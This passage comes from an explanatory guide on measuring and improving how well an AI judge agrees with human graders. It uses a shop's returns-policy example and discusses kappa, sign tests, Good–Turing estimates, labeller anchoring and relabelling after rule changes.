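Repeating the measurement until it reaches the target makes the problem worse. Suppose two experts really agree 75% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.5 on balanced data. They have about a 16% chance of reaching a kappa of 0.61 on any one batch of 50 outputs, and a 59% chance of reaching it at least once in five fresh batches, even if none of their edits helps. If they relabel the same 50 outputs after discussing them, the result is even weaker evidence, because they may remember what they decided.

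The ceiling on a judge's agreement with human labels is usually higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), for example, an AI labelling system agreed with three experts on 95.7% of labels, while the experts agreed with one another on 92.6%. Chrome for Developers also claims that a judge can't be more aligned than the people who built it, but this is wrong as a limit on agreement.

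No single kappa threshold suits every task. When two experts labelled how AI models respond to being challenged, Alnasser and colleagues found a kappa of 0.91 on whether the model apologised, but only 0.54 on what it did with its original claim. A judge with a kappa of 0.61 would be far below the experts' agreement on the first question and slightly above it on the second.

Kappa also depends on how rare failures are. Suppose two graders each fail 10 of 200 replies, but have only five of those failures in common. They agree on 95% of replies, yet their kappa is only 0.47. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* had similarly lopsided labels, so it also reported an adjusted kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50% for a yes-or-no question. The adjusted figure for the two graders is 2 × 0.95 − 1, or 0.90, which is high even though each grader passed half of the replies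 the other failed.

The targets that Chrome for Developers sets for the judge take account of how harmful different mistakes are. The judge should catch every toxic slogan, even if it flags some harmless ones, but for brand fit it should balance the two kinds of error. Testing against a 100% target still takes a large set of examples, because a judge that misses one toxic slogan in four has a 6% chance of catching all ten in a small set.

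Whatever the target, stopping is justified only if the remaining disagreements include no known label errors, dangerous mistakes, or groups of cases with a shared cause that the team could easily fix. Persistent differences, rare gaps that the owner has chosen to leave open, and scattered minor errors with no common cause may remain.

The remaining errors also shouldn't favour one side of a comparison the team wants to make. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) tested whether models describe data less faithfully when the data contradict known facts. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge, the measured loss in faithfulness was 0.177 points on a five-point scale. With Kimi K3, which matched human labels better, it was 0.049. DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human labels on 80.9% of cases, but that overall figure doesn't show whether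 the errors favour one side. A shop comparing two versions of its assistant could be misled in the same way.

### Testing the edit on fresh replies

To test its revision, the returns team takes 200 recent replies that weren't used to write it. People label them under the owner's current rulings, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge grades every reply twice, once with the old text and once with the new.

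| | New text matches the label | New text differs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old text matches the label | 160 | 6 | 166 |
| Old text differs | 21 | 13 | 34 |
| Total | 181 | 19 | 200 |

Agreement rises from 83% to 90.5%. The revision fixed 21 replies and broke 6, and the other 173 came out the same under both texts. If the revision made no real difference, each of the 27 changed replies would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like 27 tosses of a coin. The exact sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 6, in either direction:

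p = 2 × [C(27,0) + C(27,1) + … + C(27,6)] / 2²⁷ ≈ 0.006

Here C(27,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 27 replies. A split this uneven would occur by chance about six times in a thousand, so the revision very probably helped.

The 95% interval is about ±4 points around the new text's 90.5% and about ±5 points around the old text's 83%. The intervals overlap, so a team that looked only at them might conclude that the revision made no clear difference. The sign test is more sensitive because it compares the two texts on the same replies, so an unusually hard sample can't give either one an advantage.

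A smaller change would be harder to detect. If an edit fixed four replies and broke one, p would be about 0.38, and the team would have almost no evidence that it helped. Even an edit that breaks nothing has to fix at least six replies before p falls below the usual 5% threshold. With 200 replies, the team therefore can't use this test to confirm an improvement of less than 3 percentage points.

The test covers the whole revision, including the country-specific terms the team added to the judge's prompt. To measure the effect of the wording alone, the team would need a third run with the old wording and the new terms.

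Shahidi and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares fixes with breaks in the same way. Their judge decided whether an AI agent's code changes were correct, and software tests supplied the labels. On 85 held-out tasks, 13 of them failures, the rewritten prompt raised Scott's π, a close relative of kappa, from 0.36 to 0.60. Part of the gain could have come from moving the pass mark, so they also reset the old prompt's pass mark on the training cases and compared the two prompts again. The new prompt still did better in each of three repeat runs (p ≤ 0.013).

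They used separate sets of cases for revising the prompt, choosing the best version, and running the final test, because a held-out set becomes a less independent test each time someone looks at it. If *NewsBench* checked the same held-out examples in every round and used the weak areas to guide its edits, those examples effectively became part of the reading set. The same will happen to the returns team's 200 replies if the team edits the text again after reading the 19 disagreements.

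Held-out sets are often too small. Chrome for Developers recommends 15 to 20 fresh samples for the judge's final test. If the judge matches the labels on 18 of 20, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The guide also suggests resampling the labelled set ten times to show that high scores aren't luck. This gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance, but it can't show whether the edits work only on those cases, because every resample comes from the same set.

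The fresh cases must also resemble the system's current output. When Shahidi and colleagues updated the judge for another coding agent at Meta, its correct verdicts rose from 10 to 13 on 17 recent code changes but fell from 12 to 8 on 16 older ones. Most of the older changes came from workflows that had since become rare, so a team that tested only on those would have kept the wrong prompt. The samples are tiny, but the pattern is plausible.

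### Reading the 19 remaining disagreements

Agreement of 90.5% would satisfy many teams. The returns team reads the remaining disagreements anyway and finds six causes.

| What happened | Cases | Cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge fails a reply for leaving out postage that the customer pays | 6 | Judge error | Add a contrasting example |
| The reply makes a loose claim, such as "refunds take a few days" | 5 | Persistent difference | Report it |
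| The customer ordered in one country and had the item delivered to another | 4 | Underspecified criterion | Ask the owner which country counts |
| The grader clicked the wrong verdict | 2 | Label error | Correct the labels |
| The reply gives the fee in the wrong currency | 1 | Judge error | Watch for more |
| The customer is a business with its own contract | 1 | Underspecified criterion | Ask the owner |

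The revision introduced the errors in the six postage cases. The new text made the judge look for charges, and it now fails replies that leave out the postage, even though the definition of a return fee excludes postage. One contrasting example may fix this, so the team should edit once more despite the good overall figure.

The team may not be able to prove that the next edit works. If the edit corrected the judge's verdict on six of another 200 replies and introduced one new error, p would be 0.125. A better test would use replies to customers who pay their own postage, where the mistake is common, together with a random sample to check for new errors. The team can stop revising when no remaining group of errors is large or serious enough to justify that effort.

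### Estimating the causes nobody has seen

Two of the six causes appeared only once, which suggests there are others the team hasn't seen. The Good–Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses this idea to make an estimate.

Imagine setting aside one of the 19 disagreements and reading the other 18 first. The one set aside would show the team a new cause only if no other case shared its cause. That is true of the currency case and the business contract, and of none of the other 17. So if the team had read the cases in random order, the last one would have brought a new cause 2 times in 19. The same fraction is a reasonable estimate for the next disagreement:

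chance of a new cause ≈ causes seen exactly once / disagreements read = 2/19 ≈ 11%

The estimate assumes that the 19 cases are a random sample of disagreements and that the next one will come from the same source. A new version of the assistant, a change of judge model or the January rush of returned gifts would break the second assumption. The cases must also be independent, because five replies to one persistent customer could make a rare cause look common.

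The result also depends on how finely the reader divides the causes. Someone who treated each of the four cross-border orders as a separate cause would count six single cases and estimate 32%. The team should therefore group the disagreements by what would fix them before doing the calculation. Because the numbers are small, another sample might easily contain no single cases or four, which would give about 0% or 21%.

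Fixing known causes raises the estimated share of disagreements that have unfamiliar causes. If the postage edit works, 13 disagreements remain and the estimate becomes 2/13, or 15%, although nothing has got worse. The rate per reply is steadier for tracking progress. Two causes that each appeared once in 200 replies suggest that about 1% of future replies will produce a disagreement with an unfamiliar cause. The estimate doesn't measure how serious those disagreements will be, and it doesn't count mistakes that the judge and the human grader share.

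### Agreement can rise without better criteria

If the returns grader had seen the judge's reasons and deferred to the judge on 11 of the original 32 disagreements, agreement would have risen from 84% to 89.5% without any change to the criterion.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much a model's suggestions change human labels. In their main experiment, crowdworkers assigned themes to 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, and others saw none.

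GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the labels of people who saw no suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole gain came from changes in the human labels. The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of people also chose rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared.

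Some of that shift may have improved the labels, because a suggestion can remind someone of a theme they missed. But it changed the findings as well as the score. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared 4 times in the unassisted labels and 19 times in the assisted ones. The experiment used crowdworkers, subjective themes and older models, and it showed suggested labels without reasons. Experts applying a returns policy might follow the suggestions less often.

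People who see the same suggestions also tend to agree with one another. When GPT-4's labels were preselected, the share of those labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%. This is a problem for Chrome for Developers' suggestion to save time by having a model draft labels and reasons for experts to correct. Experts who correct the same draft may reach a kappa of 0.61 without sharing an understanding of the rubric.

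*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found that showing people a model's answers had only a small effect on agreement. Two people checked the model's emotion labels for 40 Polish texts, and agreement was between 70% and 80%. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the answers. This is weak evidence that seeing the answers is harmless, because the study used only two people and 40 texts and didn't report how much agreement fell.

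Teams skip blind labels because they take longer to collect. In *RobustMAD* (2026), five experts saw GPT-5's scores and explanations for 370 answers and marked whether they agreed. The paper acknowledges that blind scoring would reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, but rejects it as too laborious. To limit the bias, the team chose experts who had not worked on the questions and reference answers. That may prevent attachment to the reference answers, but it doesn't reduce the influence of GPT-5's score. A less laborious compromise is to collect blind labels only for the final test.

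Edits that fit only the cases the team has read can also raise agreement. Kochelka and colleagues tuned a judge's prompt on 540 human-labelled outputs, using DeepSeek as the judge. They then froze the prompt, labelled 108 new outputs, and ran five judge configurations on both sets. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives less weight to small disagreements than to large ones.

| Judge | Cases used for tuning | Fresh cases |
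|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

DeepSeek's exact matches fell from 54.8% to 48.1%, which may have been due to overfitting. The other judges held steady with the same prompt, so the fresh cases were probably no harder. The edits may have corrected DeepSeek's particular mistakes on the 540 outputs without improving its judgments in general. Still, with only 108 cases, so small a drop could be chance.

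A third misleading rise occurs when edits make several AI judges agree with one another but bring them no closer to people.

### Why revisions may never settle

Edits can undo one another. The returns team told the judge to look for fees, and the judge began failing replies over postage. If the team now writes "Do not fail a reply over postage", the judge may start accepting replies that call a deducted fee "postage", and the next edit will bring back the false fails. The errors then alternate between false passes and false fails, while overall agreement hardly changes.

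Changing the worked examples can overshoot in the same way. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge graded answers to questions about videos after seeing different sets of examples. When a quarter or half of the examples were acceptances, its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human consensus. When most were acceptances, its rate was 29.5 points above the human rate on one dataset and 19.5 points above it on the other. Its kappa with people was no higher than with the balanced sets. Only one set leaned towards acceptance, and it also had a different mix of question types, so the balance of verdicts may not explain the whole increase.

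Shahidi and colleagues try to prevent such swings by requiring that every new reason to fail a code change come with a reason to pass one. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) instead uses prompts that have a model compare each new rule with the earlier ones. If they conflict, the model must decide whether the new case is a special exception or exposes a basic flaw in the old rule. It then looks for cases that the new rule would get wrong if applied too broadly. A team can do the same by hand, and rerun the cases behind all its earlier rulings after every edit.

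The owner's standard can change too. Shankar and colleagues observed that people's criteria drifted during grading. Chrome for Developers suggests that an expert working alone relabel a random 10% of the data a week later without seeing the earlier labels. This is a good check, but it covers only five cases in a 50-case set. An expert who would change one label in ten has a 59% chance of repeating all five labels. Relabelling 30 cases would reduce that chance to 4%.

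Some tasks are too broad for one criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* gives the example of a business chatbot that promises to do anything a user wants. For such a product, each batch of disagreements may have new causes, and the Good–Turing estimate will stay high however many edits the team makes. The team should then narrow the task or write separate criteria for its main parts. Husain also lists unrealistic expectations of agreement as one reason the process fails, and advises addressing the reason instead of forcing the judge to match the human labels.

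The judge may also lack information that no prompt can supply. When Shahidi and colleagues reran their loop without showing the judge a correct version of each code change, agreement on 85 tasks reached only 0.35. A second model, which saw the judge's input and the true outcome, had to explain each label or abstain. It explained all 72 passes but abstained on 12 of the 13 failures, because the failures showed up only in hidden software tests. Two teams of engineers each reviewed 25 failures on which the model had abstained. One team called only two of them incorrect, and the other only three. When people can't see the fault either, the judge needs more information.

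Abstentions are a less reliable guide to wrong labels. When the researchers deliberately relabelled some failed changes as passes, the model kept most of the false labels.

### Relabelling after a rule change

Every ruling makes some old labels out of date. If the team keeps an old "pass" label on a reply that left out the return fee, measured agreement will fall because the judge follows the new rule, and the next edit may push the judge back towards the old rule.

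The protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) requires that after any revision to a scoring rule, the affected cases be labelled again before final results are reported. The study tested how AI agents react when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. An AI judge scored whether the agents accepted the blame and how they used the evidence. To check the judge, two experts independently labelled 60 runs without seeing its results. The researchers fixed the scoring definitions before choosing those runs.

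Two experts agreed on 90.0% of labels about accepting blame and 91.7% of labels about evidence. A third expert settled their disagreements, and the researchers kept the original labels. The judge matched the final expert labels 85.0% of the time on accepting blame and 88.3% on evidence.

Deciding which cases a change affects is the hard part. The change to the returns criterion affects all replies about orders with a return fee and all replies that only ask for the customer's country, whether or not the judge and the grader agreed. Someone who hasn't seen the judge's verdicts should relabel these replies. If two people do it, they should work independently and then discuss only the cases they disagree on, as *Thomson* (2026) recommends.

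If the team has made many small changes, reviewing everything once at the end is safer. Kochelka and colleagues extended their guidelines whenever they met an unclear example, then rechecked all their scores against the finished version. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends measuring agreement again after each round. The team should score the old and new texts against the same updated labels so that it can tell whether the judge or the standard changed.

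### What to do with the cases that remain

Some disagreements will remain after every sensible edit, and the team can report them openly. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), the annotator instructions left one boundary unclear, and one annotator consistently read it differently from the others. The researchers clarified the boundary afterwards but reported the affected results as not measurable, because choosing a reading after seeing the labels would have let them choose the result.

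*RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation, lets annotators mark a case as underdetermined during labelling when the policy and the evidence don't settle it. Their training isn't meant to force agreement on ambiguous cases. A team that sets such cases aside should also publish how many there were. For the returns replies, the dashboard could show the pass rate with a note that people disagree about loose claims in 5 of every 200 replies.

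Sending cases to people works when software can recognise those cases before the judge grades them. For example, an order record shows whether the billing and delivery countries differ, so the shop could send all replies about cross-border orders to a person until the owner decides which country's terms apply. The shop can't send only the replies on which the judge and a person would disagree, because a person would have to grade every reply to find them.

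If the judge remains unreliable on most of a criterion, or makes a kind of mistake the shop can't accept, the team should stop using it for that criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* says some teams will have to rely more on human labels. This takes less work than it may seem if the shop only needs an overall pass rate. A person who grades 100 random replies and passes 80 has measured the rate to within about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to notice a sharp decline in quality, but a sample can't replace a judge that has to check each reply before a customer sees it.
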